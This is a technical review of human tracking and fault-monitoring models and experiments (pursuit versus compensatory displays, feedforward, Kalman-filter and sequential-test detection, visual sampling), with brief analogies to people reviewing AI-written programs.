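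Unlike a higher feedback gain, feedforward lets an operator respond strongly to the reference without bringing the loop closer to oscillation, because the loop's stability depends on the denominator, which doesn't contain $Y_t$. Wasicko and colleagues suggest that feedback is then needed only for fine corrections and for keeping the controlled element stable.

People also respond to the reference with a delay. Suppose that an operator has learned the inverse perfectly but applies it $\tau$ seconds late, so that $Y_t = e^{-j\omega\tau}/Y_c$. The numerator becomes $1 - e^{-j\omega\tau}$, and its size is

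$$\left|1 - e^{-j\omega\tau}\right| = \sqrt{2 - 2\cos\omega\tau} = 2\left|\sin\frac{\omega\tau}{2}\right|$$

If the feedback stays the same, feedforward multiplies the error by this factor. The table applies it to the worked example for the crossover model, with $\omega_c = 4.3$ rad/s and $\tau = 0.14$ seconds:

| Frequency of the reference (rad/s) | Relative error with feedback only | Factor from feedforward | Relative error with both |
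|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 4.3 | 1.07 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| 8.6 | 1.78 | 1.13 | 2.01 |

Feedforward removes 86 per cent of the error left by feedback at 1 rad/s, and 41 per cent at 4.3 rad/s. The factor reaches 1 when $\omega\tau = \pi/3$, or about 7.5 rad/s, and feedforward increases the error for faster movements. With feedforward, steering is better than leaving the stick alone up to about 5.4 rad/s, compared with about 4 rad/s without it, which is a much smaller gain than the first rows might suggest. So the reference helps most with slow movements, which feedback already handles fairly well.

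These figures are optimistic. The delay of 0.14 seconds comes from one instructor pilot with a compensatory display. *Effects of Preview on Human Control Behavior in Tracking Tasks* (Van der El, Pool and colleagues, 2018) gives a delay of 0.23 seconds for one person who used a pursuit display with speed control, and this delay doesn't include the slow response of the muscles. With a delay of 0.23 seconds, the benefit ends at about 4.6 rad/s.

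An operator can do slightly better by responding less strongly to fast movements. For a known frequency, the best strength is $\cos\omega\tau$ times the full inverse, which leaves a factor of $\sin\omega\tau$ if the delay is under a quarter of a cycle. At 7.5 rad/s, responding at half strength reduces the factor from 1 to 0.87. Real operators seem to do something similar. According to Mulder and colleagues, experiments by Drop with predictable targets such as ramps showed a feedforward response that resembled the inverse up to a certain frequency and weakened above it.

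Prediction is a more effective remedy. If an operator responds to where the circle will be $\tau$ seconds from now, the delay cancels and the numerator is zero again. Mulder and colleagues report effective delays close to zero for predictable targets, so the third advantage in their list can make up for the main weakness of the fourth. A preview display makes prediction unnecessary. In van der El and colleagues' 2018 experiments, operators used preview to cancel most of their own delay and the lag of the controlled element.

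Feedforward also depends on knowing the controlled element. Suppose the controlled element in the example suddenly loses half its gain and the operator does not adjust. At 1 rad/s, the relative error roughly doubles with feedback alone, from 0.23 to 0.45, and rises sevenfold with feedforward, from 0.03 to 0.23. The error with feedforward is still smaller, but the change is much easier to notice. The same arithmetic would apply to an autopilot with fixed feedforward, so a person monitoring it might find a failure easier to spot, unless the autopilot adapts to the failure. Writing prompts from a specification carries a similar risk. It works well once a person has learned how the AI system interprets instructions, but after an update to the system, the same prompts may produce errors she has not seen before.

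### Why no pursuit model has become standard

The crossover model succeeds in large part because a compensatory display leaves the operator little choice of strategy. Operators have more choice with a pursuit display, and researchers can't fully distinguish the strategies they choose.

The formula for perfect tracking depends on which channels are in the fit. Van der El and colleagues used the reference and the output in 2018, so their perfect response to the reference is $Y_x + 1/Y_c$ instead of $1/Y_c$. The two formulas agree because the response to the reference in their fit also includes the response to the error. But a reader who compares "the feedforward" from two papers without checking the channels may be comparing different quantities.

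In 1966, Wasicko and colleagues proposed a simple model in which the operator gives the same feedback as with a compensatory display and adds feedforward that approximates the inverse of the controlled element. To test it, they took the feedback they had measured with the compensatory display and calculated what feedforward would explain the rest of the pursuit data. For the more difficult controlled elements, this feedforward resembled the inverse only at low frequencies, up to just below the crossover. They also tried a model in which the operator responds to the error and the output but not to the reference. It gave no useful interpretation.

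They acknowledge other combinations of channels would fit equally well. Their calculation also assumes the feedback doesn't change with the display. If it does, the difference will look like feedforward. Drop's experiments offer some support for this assumption, because people responded to the error much as they do with a compensatory display and an unpredictable target. However, all the data in the 1966 report come from one very experienced operator.

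*Pursuit Tracking and Higher Levels of Skill Development in the Human Pilot* (Hess, 1981) extended an existing compensatory model. In the extended model, the operator keeps the lead or lag that suits the controlled element and also feeds the speed of the reference through that lead or lag. At low frequencies, this effectively inverts the controlled element, so the operator doesn't need to learn a separate inverse. Hess intended the final model to cover all three stages of skill, but Mulder and colleagues count it among the attempts that did not lead to a generally accepted model.

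The most ambitious claim comes from van der El and colleagues, who wrote in 2020 that a "full quantitative theory" of manual tracking was now available. Their operator corrects the gap between the output and a processed version of the reference. They point out that this is mathematically equivalent to the older arrangement with feedforward alongside feedback, and prefer it because its parameters are easier to interpret. Setting one parameter to 1, with no look-ahead or smoothing, turns it back into a compensatory model, so one structure covers compensatory, pursuit and preview displays. (Van der El, Pool and colleagues (2025), in *Erratum*, correct two interchanged parameters for preview displays, which doesn't affect the pursuit results.)

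"Full" is too strong, given the limits described in their own discussion. They had not tested how the target's speed affects operators with speed control, and they call for tests with more complex controlled elements and with slower references, such as those in everyday driving. They also did not find a set of rules as simple and comprehensive as those of the crossover model. Mulder and colleagues, an overlapping group, more cautiously called the model a good candidate in 2019. They expect any model with constant properties to miss part of what skilled operators do, because skilled operators learn patterns in the target's movement and adjust to them.

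Adaptation is still the weakest part of the theory. Mulder, Pool and colleagues write in *Neuroscience Perspectives on Adaptive Manual Control with Pursuit Displays* (2022) that models of operators who adapt have not progressed much since a 1969 review. A newer model, in *An adaptive human pilot model with reaction time delay* (2026), does adapt and includes the pilot's delay, but its purpose is narrower. It predicts how pilots will interact with adaptive controllers, so that engineers can evaluate those controllers in simulation before a person flies with them.

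## Models of the monitor who watches and does not steer

A model of an operator who steers predicts how the control stick moves from moment to moment. A monitor doesn't use the stick, so a model of her has to predict whether she reports a fault and how long after it begins. She has no control loop to keep stable, so she only has to judge whether the system is still behaving normally, which requires some idea of normal behaviour.

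### Expectation, evidence and a decision rule

In Wickens and Kessel's account of detection, the monitor compares current evidence with an *internal model*, which is her expectation of what the system does when it works, including how much it usually varies. She receives the evidence through one or more channels, such as sight. Because the evidence is noisy, she adds it up over time and reports a fault when the total difference from her expectation exceeds her criterion.

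The expected variation matters as much as the expected value. A gap of 1.5 centimetres between the cross and the circle will make a monitor suspicious if she knows that the cross normally stays within 1 centimetre, but not if she thinks that gaps of up to 3 centimetres are normal.

Wickens and Kessel expect a monitor to have a vaguer internal model than an operator, who knows her own commands. Only a pursuit display lets a monitor compare input with response, and even then the autopilot's corrections are hard to tell from gusts, so the monitor has to accept the effects of both as normal. In a later experiment, reported in *The Internal Model*, Kessel and Wickens found that people monitored a system better if they had steered it before, which fits their expectation.

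Monitoring also has advantages. It is less work than steering, as Ephrath and Curry (1977) confirmed with pilots in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*. If the autopilot doesn't adapt to a fault, the error also stays on the screen. An operator who steers and adapts to the fault removes the visible error herself. Most of the remaining evidence is then in the feel of her own hand movements, and people tend to trust their eyes over their hands when the two conflict.

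Wickens and Kessel concluded that these factors interact too much for anyone to predict precisely who detects faults better, so almost any result would fit the framework. Gawron's *Is Something Wrong?* (2019) quotes a rule of thumb that Thomas Sheridan proposed in 1976. A person should steer when the error alone would not reveal a fault, and monitor when steering would distract from other displays that might reveal it.

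### Why waiting does not always help

Wickens and Kessel argue that a monitor who waits won't become steadily more accurate, even though she collects more evidence, because her internal model keeps learning. If a fault persists, she gradually comes to treat the faulty behaviour as normal, and the difference she is adding up shrinks. Accuracy should therefore be best at some intermediate delay.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could make her miss a fault altogether. Suppose a fault shifts the output by $d$ centimetres, and her idea of normal moves towards the new position with a time constant of 10 seconds. The difference she perceives after $t$ seconds is $d\,e^{-t/10}$, and its total over time never exceeds $10d$. If she needs a total of 25 before she reports anything, she will report a shift of 3 centimetres after about 18 seconds, but she will never report a shift of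 2 centimetres, because the total stays below 20.

The evidence for this drift is thin. In pretests where the fault stayed in place, Wickens and Kessel found that reports peaked about 3 seconds after the fault and fell to a steady baseline by 6 seconds. Drift would produce that pattern, but so would a simpler process in which people notice the obvious faults quickly and never notice the others. In the experiment itself, the system returned to normal after 6 seconds, which left little time for expectations to change.

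If the drift is real, it is a reason to show a separate reference to someone who doesn't steer. A reviewer who has seen fifty programs with free shipping above 60 euros may start to think of 60 as the right number, but the number in the specification is still 50. The specification doesn't cover everything her judgment might drift on, such as how many attempts an AI agent normally needs. She can judge that only by her own idea of normal.

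### The optimal control model and its estimator

Wickens and Kessel describe the internal model in words, but calculating when a monitor will report a fault requires a number for what she expects at each moment. The *optimal control model*, which David Kleinman, Sheldon Baron and William Levison developed around 1970, offers a way to calculate that number.

The optimal control model originally described operators. It assumes that a well-trained operator performs almost as well as a controller engineered within the same human limits. She sees the display slightly late and with random noise added. An *estimator* uses these observations to infer the system's probable state, and a predictor compensates for the delay. She then chooses the commands that minimise a weighted sum of squared error and control effort, and her muscles add some lag and noise. The crossover model summarises the measured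 behaviour of operators, whereas the optimal control model derives their behaviour from a goal.

A model of a monitor can drop the commands and the muscles, and keep the noisy observation and the estimator. Gai (1975), in *Psychophysical Models for Signal Detection with Time Varying Uncertainty*, did this in a doctoral thesis that Renwick Curry supervised. The estimator is a Kalman filter, a standard method for following a changing quantity through noisy measurements:

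$$\dot{\hat{x}} = F\hat{x} + K\,(y - H\hat{x})$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the estimated state of the system, and $F$ describes how that state changes by itself. $H\hat{x}$ is what the display should show if the estimate is right, and $y$ is what the person sees. The difference in brackets is the *prediction error*. The gain $K$ determines how strongly this error changes the estimate, and is high when observations are reliable.

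An operator's estimator has an extra term for the effect of her own commands. A monitor doesn't know the autopilot's commands, so she has to treat the autopilot and the aircraft as one system and predict what they will do together.

As long as the monitor's model of the system is correct, the prediction errors average zero and are independent of each other. If a fault adds a constant offset to the display, the average moves away from zero. But the estimator partly follows the offset, as if it were a real movement. Take the simplest case, a signal that tends to return to zero at a rate $a$. Gai's equations then imply that an offset of $m$ first shifts the prediction errors by the full $m$, and later only by

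$$\frac{a}{a+K}\,m$$

With $a = 1$ and $K = 3$ per second, a quarter of the offset remains. If the signal wanders freely and has no normal position ($a = 0$), none of it remains, so the monitor has to detect the fault soon after it begins. This resembles the drift that Wickens and Kessel describe, but it has a different cause, because here the monitor's model of the system never changes.

### Adding up the prediction errors

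Gai first tried a simple decision rule, in which a person reports a fault when the prediction error is large at that instant. The rule failed because the prediction error had no special value one reaction time before people pressed the button. He concluded that people accumulate the errors, and turned to the *sequential test* that the statistician Abraham Wald had developed in the 1940s.

After each observation, the test allows three choices: report a fault, declare the system normal, or keep looking. Suppose the prediction errors $\varepsilon_i$ have a standard deviation of 1 and that a fault would shift their average from 0 to $d$. The evidence after $n$ samples is

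$$S_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} d\left(\varepsilon_i - \frac{d}{2}\right)$$

Each term is the logarithm of how much more probable that sample is with a fault than without one. The test reports a fault when $S_n$ rises above $\ln\frac{1-P_\text{miss}}{P_\text{FA}}$, where $P_\text{miss}$ and $P_\text{FA}$ are the acceptable rates of misses and false alarms. It reports that the system is normal when $S_n$ falls below $\ln\frac{P_\text{miss}}{1-P_\text{FA}}$. If both rates are 1 per cent, the limits are $\pm\ln 99$, or about $\pm 4.6$.

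With a fault present, each sample adds $d^2/2$ on average. For a shift of half a standard deviation this is 0.125, so the test needs about $0.98 \times 4.6 / 0.125 = 36$ samples. (The factor 0.98 allows for the 1 per cent of tests that end at the wrong limit.)

| Shift (standard deviations) | Average evidence per sample | Average number of samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 36 |
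| 0.25 | 0.031 | 144 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 900 |

Detecting a shift in quality that is half as large takes four times as many samples. To tell whether an update to an AI system has lowered the quality of the programs it writes by a quarter of a standard deviation, a reviewer has to score about 144 of them. The samples must also be independent, so scoring the same program twice, or checking a slowly changing signal twice as often, does not provide twice the evidence.

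The same arithmetic suggests how a pursuit display could help a monitor. The autopilot's error grows whenever the target moves fast. A monitor who sees only the error has to treat this growth as unexplained variation, but one who also sees the target can predict some of it. If seeing the target halves the standard deviation of her prediction errors, a fault that was a quarter of a standard deviation becomes half of one, and she needs 36 samples instead of 144. How much of the variation a real person could predict this way is unknown and surely depends on the task.

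Wald's test assumes that a fault is either present from the start or never occurs, but a monitor usually watches a system that works for a long time before it fails. If the monitor kept adding every sample to the sum, 1,000 normal samples would lower it to about −125 in the half-deviation example. After a fault began, it would take another 1,000 samples to bring the sum back to zero. Gai therefore adopted Chien's modification, which resets the sum to zero whenever it becomes negative.

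Resetting also gives ordinary noise many fresh chances to reach the upper limit, so the limit has to go up. In the example it rises from 4.6 to about 6.1 if false alarms are to be no more frequent than in a series of separate Wald tests. Detection then takes about 41 samples on average, with a false alarm every 3,600 samples or so. For someone who takes five independent samples a second, that means 8 seconds to detect a fault and a false alarm every 12 minutes. Reducing false alarms to one in eight hours raises the detection time only to about 14 seconds. (These figures use a common approximation that ignores how far the sum overshoots the limit.)

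This *normative* result describes the best use of the evidence, not what people do. An ideal monitor loses little by being cautious and never tires, whereas real people tend to detect less as a long watch goes on.

### How people compare with the test

Gai tested the model on two graduate students. They watched a bar that wandered up and down around a fixed line. In every trial, about 4 seconds after the start, the average position of the bar moved up or down by one of four amounts, and the student pressed one of two buttons to show the direction. In one session a trial lasted until the student answered, and in another it ended after 10 seconds. The mean detection times were:

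| Shift (standard deviations of the bar's normal movement) | No time limit: student 1 | No time limit: student 2 | 10-second trials: student 1 | 10-second trials: student 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20.9 s | 17.0 s | 4.4 s | 4.8 s |
| 1 | 11.5 s | 7.5 s | 3.5 s | 4.2 s |
| 2 | 5.2 s | 4.2 s | 2.8 s | 3.4 s |
| 3 | 4.2 s | 3.1 s | 2.6 s | 2.5 s |

Without a time limit, halving the shift roughly doubled the students' detection time, whereas it quadruples the time in the table for the ideal test. The two differ because the ideal test is set in advance for the true size of the fault. Gai's model is not given that size, so it always uses a test tuned to a small shift of a quarter of a standard deviation. With limits set for 1 per cent errors, such a test takes about 49 samples to detect a shift of 0.5, 21 for a shift of 1 and 10 for a shift of 2, which is closer to the students' pattern.

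Gai also tested ramps, which are shifts that grow steadily. If people add up prediction errors, they should detect a ramp six times as steep about 2.4 times as fast. Both students were about 2.3 times as fast. Together, the step and ramp results are fairly good evidence that these two people added up the errors over time.

The 10-second trials are harder to interpret. Gai attributes the shorter times to a falling criterion, meaning that the students knew a shift had to come and became readier to report one as time ran out. He chose the mathematical form of this change because it fitted the students' data best. The time limit also caused some of the shortening, because only about 6 seconds remained after the shift, so no answer could take 20 seconds.

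The model's other figures were also partly fitted to the data. Gai set its false-alarm rate from the students' false alarms and found the parameters by trial and error. He then applied the model to automatic landings in a Boeing 707 simulator, again with two people, one of them an Air Force pilot. They watched for faults in the glide slope indicator, which shows the height error relative to the landing path, and in the airspeed indicator. Most of the parameters came from the earlier experiment, and the model still fitted well, which is better evidence for it than the first fit. But for a second set of landings with slower faults, he again adjusted a parameter to get a good fit.

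Gai and Curry (1977), in *Failure Detection by Pilots During Automatic Landing*, presented this version of the model to a wider audience. *An experimental analysis of human monitoring behavior in multivariable failure detection tasks* describes a broader test of the same kind of model, varying the number of displays, the speeds and the fault sizes. Overall agreement with the model was good, and the deviations at which people responded suggested a constant detection strategy.

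All of these faults were offsets added to a signal. If a controlled element becomes sluggish, the prediction errors may grow in both directions without shifting their average, and a test for a shifted average would be slow to detect the change. Gai's bar also moved around a fixed line, so the students had the equivalent of a compensatory display. His experiments support the idea that people accumulate evidence, but they don't show whether a separate moving reference helps them.

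Another of his experiments suggests that people may not accumulate evidence neutrally. He made a signal stronger with each look and asked for a decision after each one. People tended to repeat their last decision even when it was wrong, and the first decision influenced later ones even though it was based on the weakest evidence. If reviewers behave similarly, someone who has approved the first draft of a program will need more evidence to reject the second draft than a colleague who hasn't seen the first.

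### How often a monitor has to look

The sequential test counts samples, but a monitor with several displays can't look at all of them at once. Gai's landing model, following later work on the optimal control model, represents divided attention by making each observation noisier. If a pilot spends 40 per cent of the time on one instrument, the noise in observations of it is multiplied by 2.5, and at 10 per cent it is multiplied by 10. This simplifies calculation but does not predict when the pilot will look at each instrument.

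The psychologist John Senders addressed that question in the 1950s and 1960s. He started from the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, which states that $2W$ samples per second are enough to reconstruct a signal whose bandwidth, or highest frequency, is $W$ cycles per second. A monitor should therefore look at a dial twice as often if its pointer can move twice as fast. Three dials with bandwidths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 cycles per second need 0.2, 0.4 and 1 looks per second, or 1.6 in total. If each look takes 0.4 seconds, this occupies 64 per cent of the monitor's time. A fourth dial with a bandwidth of 1 cycle per second would need two more looks per second and bring the total to 144 per cent, so she would have to miss something.

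The theorem is normative, and it requires more looks than a monitor needs, because she only has to notice when a pointer goes out of range, not reconstruct its whole path. She also needs only half as many looks if each one is long enough to show the pointer's speed as well as its position.

Senders did find that people follow the general pattern. He had five people watch six dials, and the number of glances at a dial rose linearly with its bandwidth, as Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018) recount in *Visual sampling processes revisited*. But he did not record where the pointers were when people looked, so he couldn't tell whether people were following a learned schedule or reacting to the pointers' movements. Eisma and colleagues therefore repeated and extended the experiment with modern eye tracking.

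A fast-moving pointer also attracts attention in peripheral vision. In *Expectancy or Salience?*, Eisma, Bakay and de Winter repeated Senders' experiments with a window that follows the person's gaze, a method that can separate the effect of what people expect from the effect of what catches their eye. The difference matters for reviewing text because a wrong threshold in a program doesn't move and draw the reviewer's eye, so she has to know where to look.

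The sampling theorem does not consider what a look costs or how much harm an unseen fault does. Sheridan did so in 1970, in a model of a supervisor who weighs the cost of each look against the value of fresh information, which declines as the information ages. A simpler version for faults shows how this works. Suppose a look costs $c$ and always reveals a fault, faults occur every $M$ hours on average, and an unseen fault costs $k$ per hour. If the supervisor looks every $T$ hours, a fault goes unseen for $T/2$ hours on average, and the total cost per hour is

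$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{kT}{2M}$$

This is lowest at $T = \sqrt{2cM/k}$. If a look costs 1 euro, faults come every 100 hours and an unseen fault costs 50 euros an hour, she should look every 2 hours. If the system improves and faults come only every 400 hours, she should look every 4 hours, and the average fault will go unseen for twice as long. So a supervisor who seldom checks a reliable system may be acting sensibly, but only if she has the fault rate right. The less often she looks, the longer she will take to discover that the rate has changed.

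## Tracking experiments that compare the two displays

Experimenters have compared pursuit and compensatory displays since about 1950, almost always with people doing the steering. People usually track better with the pursuit display, in some conditions much better. How much it helps depends on the controlled element and how the reference moves, and in a few conditions people tracked slightly worse when they could see the reference.

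### Slow and fast references

In 1966, Wasicko and colleagues found only one earlier series of experiments that had measured an operator's dynamics with a pursuit display. It came from Elkind's (1956) doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Characteristics of Simple Manual Control Systems*. Elkind used the easiest controlled element, in which the output copies the hand's movement. Three members of the institute's staff moved a light, pencil-like stylus to keep a circle around a dot.

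The participants did about thirty practice runs before the experiment. Each run lasted 5 minutes, and Elkind scored the last 4 minutes. His references usually combined 40 or more sine waves of equal strength, all within a cutoff frequency. He varied the cutoff but kept the typical size of the movement the same. The table gives the mean square error divided by the mean square of the reference, so a person who left the circle in the centre would score 1.

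| Cutoff of the reference (cycles per second) | Compensatory display | Pursuit display |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| 0.24 | 0.023 | 0.010 |
| 0.40 | 0.063 | 0.024 |
| 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.067 |
| 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| 1.6 | 1.29 | 0.90 |
| 2.4 | 1.47 | 1.65 |
| 4.0 | Nobody was willing to try | 1.65 |

The pursuit display reduced this error by 37 to 65 per cent at frequencies up to 0.96 cycles per second. At 1.6 cycles per second, people with the pursuit display still did slightly better than a person who did nothing, while people with the compensatory display did worse. At 2.4 cycles per second, people did worse than doing nothing with either display, and their results were worse with the pursuit display than with the compensatory one.

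With the slowest references, more than half of the remaining error came from hand movements faster than anything in the reference. Elkind suspected muscle tremor, which neither display can reduce.

The output swung about equally wide with both displays, and most of the difference was in timing. People lagged much less when they could see the target. Elkind's explanation is that they used its speed to predict where it would be. Another of his experiments offers some support for this. When he shrank the target's movements to a tenth of their size, compensatory tracking hardly changed in relative terms, but pursuit tracking got worse and became more like compensatory tracking. He thought people couldn't see the speed of such small movements well enough to predict from them.

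Elkind ran all the pursuit tests first. This is a flaw in the design, but practice should have favoured the compensatory display, so it can't easily explain why the pursuit display did better. (Boredom could have worked the other way.)

Fast movements in the reference also made people worse at following the slow ones on both displays. This effect disappeared only when Elkind cut the fast movements to about a tenth of their size. Two participants tried to ignore the fast movements while using the pursuit display with the 2.4-cycle reference. They scored 1.34, better than the 1.65 in the table but still worse than leaving the circle alone.

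### How much of the reference has to be visible

A pursuit display can show only part of the reference's movement. Senders and Cruzen (1952), in *Tracking Performance on Combined Compensatory and Pursuit Tasks*, tested blends of the two displays for the US Air Force's Aero Medical Laboratory. Five students turned a knob to keep a circle over a spot. The reference moved only the spot with full pursuit, and only the circle, in the opposite direction, with no pursuit. In a 50 per cent blend it moved both by equal amounts, so when the spot went 2 degrees left, the circle went 2 degrees right. Every condition required the same knob movement, so differences in the scores must have come from what people saw.

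| Pursuit share | Average time on target per minute |
|---|---|
| 0% (compensatory) | 29.3 s |
| 25% | 32.7 s |
| 50% | 36.1 s |
| 75% | 37.7 s |
| 100% | 37.4 s |

Senders and Cruzen found a difference of 1.3 seconds between pursuit shares of 50 and 100 per cent (0.01 < p < 0.02), and scores levelled off only from 75 per cent. This contradicts their abstract, where they state that a share of 50 per cent or more does not differ significantly from full pursuit. Still, the 50 per cent blend provided 84 per cent of the improvement, so a scaled-down copy of the reference's movement appears to be nearly as useful as the full movement.

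The score records only whether the circle was on target, so a narrow miss counts the same as a wide one. A bigger problem is that some of the students may have partly memorised the reference. It came from a rotating cam whose profile combined only two sine waves. The cam turned once a minute and each trial lasted a minute, so every trial contained the same movement, and each student tracked it 125 times.

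Practice with the compensatory display raised people's average from about 21 seconds on the first day to about 33 on the fifth. This gain is larger than the 8-second difference between the two pure displays, and the fifth-day average was higher than the 29.5 seconds they had scored with full pursuit on their first day.

Senders and Cruzen point out that a compensatory display shows the target's movement only to the extent that the person fails to cancel it, so she sees less of it as her tracking improves. If she tracked perfectly, the mark would stay still and give her no visual information. A pursuit display, by contrast, always shows the target's position, speed and acceleration.

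The same is true for a person monitoring an autopilot. If the autopilot tracks perfectly, the mark on her compensatory display stays still whether the target is moving violently or not at all. She can't tell whether the autopilot has followed a difficult target or had nothing to do, and the first would be much stronger evidence that it works. A reviewer who sees only "no differences found" has the same problem, unless she knows how demanding the specification was.

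### One pilot and five kinds of controlled element

Both of these experiments used position control. Wasicko and colleagues tested a much wider range of control types, but with only one participant, a civilian pilot of light aircraft who had already done nearly 500 recorded tracking runs. He used a small side stick to keep a vertical line on a moving dot or, on the compensatory display, to keep the error at zero. He did three 4-minute runs in each condition and tracked the same references with both displays.

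The table gives the root mean square error with the pursuit display divided by the error with the compensatory display, so a ratio below 1 means the error was smaller with the pursuit display. The columns give the bandwidth of the reference. The fourth reference moved mainly at frequencies below about 2.4 rad/s, with weaker movements up to 14 rad/s.

| The stick sets | 1.5 rad/s | 2.5 rad/s | 4.0 rad/s | 2.4 rad/s plus weaker, faster movements | 14 rad/s |
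|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 1.1 | Same |
| Speed | 1.1 | 1.27 | Same | Same | 1.07 |
| Acceleration | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

With position control, the pursuit display reduced the error by about a fifth, but only when the reference had little fast movement. This agrees with Elkind's results, although the people, controls and laboratory were different. The pilot also worked harder with the pursuit display, moving the stick more.

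With acceleration control, the pursuit display was better for every reference, and the pilot moved the stick less. His response to slow movements lagged much less than with the compensatory display. Even a modest reduction in lag is valuable here because acceleration control leaves little phase margin. The advantage grew when Wasicko and colleagues made this controlled element unstable. For the slowest reference, the ratio fell from 0.78 to 0.71, 0.66 and 0.59 as they increased the rate at which the output diverged.

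Speed control is the exception, because the pilot never tracked better with the pursuit display. For one reference his error was 27 per cent larger, while the ratios of 1.1 and 1.07 are within the spread of the three runs. Wasicko and colleagues calculated, for each display, what gain and phase around the loop would produce his tracking if he had responded only to the error. The results for speed control differed between the displays, so he must have changed his behaviour rather than ignored the reference, but his tracking did not improve.

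The fifth controlled element mostly responded to how fast the stick moved, and the pilot's errors, gain and phase with it were practically the same on both displays. Wasicko and colleagues treat this as conclusive evidence that a pursuit display doesn't necessarily make people use the reference. Few participants would have been more likely to use it than this pilot, who was highly motivated, had years of practice and had nothing else to look at.

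Earlier experiments by other groups gave conflicting results. For acceleration control, a study that Chernikoff and Taylor published in 1957 also favoured the pursuit display, but one by Obermayer, Swartz and Muckler in 1962 found the opposite. For speed control, the studies conflict even at similar frequencies. Wasicko and colleagues looked for a flaw in method that could explain this conflict and found none. They noted, however, that the older references combined sine waves whose frequencies were multiples of each other, which may have produced patterns that people could recognise. They concluded only that, for speed control, either display can be better under highly restricted circumstances.

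With only one participant, the speed-control result may also just reflect this pilot's habit, but it has a plausible explanation. Feedforward with speed control depends on the target's speed, which is harder to judge than its position when the target moves irregularly. An operator with speed control also doesn't need to see the output's own speed, while showing that speed is a large part of a pursuit display's benefit with acceleration control.

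### References that people can predict

This explanation implies that people who control the output's speed should use the reference readily if the reference's speed is easy to see. Engineers at Delft University of Technology have tested such references, called *ramps*, in which the reference rests, moves at a constant speed to a new position and rests again, rather like the commanded pitch of an aircraft that starts to climb. The experimenters add an independent disturbance to the output so that they can separate the response to the reference from the response to the error.

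Pool, van Paassen and Mulder, in *Modeling Human Dynamics in Combined Ramp-Following and Disturbance-Rejection Tasks*, asked six experienced participants to follow gentle ramps of 1 degree per second and steep ones of 10 degrees per second, with and without a disturbance. They then fitted two models to the same stick movements. One contained only feedforward from the target, and the other contained only feedback on the error. For one participant, in the runs without a disturbance, the models explained these shares of the variation in stick position:

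| Task | Feedforward only | Feedback only |
|---|---|---|
| Speed control, gentle ramp | 96% | 51% |
| Speed control, steep ramp | 82% | 93% |
| Acceleration control, gentle ramp | 54% | 73% |
| Acceleration control, steep ramp | 51% | 94% |

The feedforward model describes the gentle ramp with speed control far better than the compensatory model does, which fits the explanation. But for the steep ramp with speed control, both models explain more than 80 per cent of what the person did, even though they assume opposite strategies. Pool and colleagues concluded that purely compensatory models describe these tasks very well despite the pursuit display and the predictable target. They also thought people might combine the two strategies or switch between them, which neither model allowed for.

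Drop, Pool and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Target Signal Shape and System Dynamics on Feedforward*, used a stricter method because remnant can look like feedforward even in the data of a person who used none. For each data set, they compared 336,000 candidate models, some with feedforward and some without. They fitted each model to the first half of the run, tested it on the second half and deducted a penalty for every extra parameter. They used a simulated operator whose strategy they knew to set the penalty high enough to prevent false detections of feedforward.

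Twelve people, all using a pursuit display, followed ramps and *parabolas*, on which the target speeds up steadily for the first half of its move and slows down steadily for the second half. Drop and colleagues tested speed control, acceleration control and a controlled element between the two.

With speed control and the intermediate element, the procedure selected a model with feedforward for all twelve people and both kinds of reference. This feedforward was close to the inverse of the controlled element at low frequencies and weakened at higher ones. With acceleration control and parabolas, ten of the twelve used feedforward that approximated the inverse, though at less than the ideal strength. With acceleration control and ramps, the results were inconsistent. Five people had a feedforward response of the right form but only about a fifth of the ideal strength. For the others, the selected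 model had either a feedforward response too simple to be the inverse or no feedforward.

Drop and colleagues had chosen the penalty by judgment, so they also tested higher ones. With speed control, the procedure kept the feedforward until the penalty was more than twenty times as high, and the fit became much worse once the feedforward was gone. With acceleration control and ramps, the procedure removed the feedforward early, and the fit hardly worsened. The clear results are therefore unlikely to depend on the exact penalty.

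The stick movements each task requires may explain this pattern. To follow a ramp with speed control, a person pushes the stick to one position and holds it. With acceleration control, she has to give a short, sharp push at the start and an opposite one at the end, at exactly the right moments. A parabola is easier with acceleration control, because it requires holding the stick on one side and then on the other. Simulations that Drop and colleagues ran beforehand are consistent with this. With realistic delays and smoothing, feedforward greatly reduced the error in speed control. It was almost useless for ramps with acceleration control, because the late push and the correction of the error added up and caused an overshoot.

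Drop and colleagues compare their work with the 1966 data and note an apparent reversal. For irregular references, there was strong evidence of feedforward with acceleration control and little with speed control, while the opposite was true for ramps. So whether people use the reference depends on how it moves, not only on how difficult the system is.

Predictability also removed the delay. With speed control and the intermediate element, the estimated feedforward delay was close to zero for ramps and negative for parabolas, where people began to move before the target did. The segments came at regular intervals, and the participants had practised extensively. Elkind had seen something similar with references limited to a narrow band of frequencies, which look like a sine wave of slowly varying size. People kept almost exactly in step with the middle of the band when they used the pursuit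 display, but could not do so with the compensatory display.

The Delft ramp experiments show that people use a visible reference and how they use it. None of them included a compensatory display, so they don't measure how much worse the same people would have done without the reference.

### The aim-point model and preview

In the general model by van der El and colleagues, the processed version of the reference that the person steers towards is an *aim point*:

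$$U = Y\,(F^* - X), \qquad F^* = K_f\,\frac{e^{j\omega\tau_f}}{T_f\, j\omega + 1}\,F$$

$U$ is the stick movement, $X$ is the output and $F$ is the reference. $F^*$ is the aim point, and $Y$ is the person's response to the gap between $F^*$ and $X$. The reference gain $K_f$ scales the reference's movement, $\tau_f$ is how far ahead the person looks, and $T_f$ smooths fast movements.

Van der El and colleagues found in 2018 that $K_f$ was above 1 with position control, about 1 with speed control and below 1 with acceleration control. These values are close to what good tracking requires. Leaving out look-ahead and smoothing, the output is

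$$X = K_f\,\frac{L}{1+L}\,F$$

where $L$ is again the person times the controlled element. The output equals the reference if $K_f = 1 + 1/L$.

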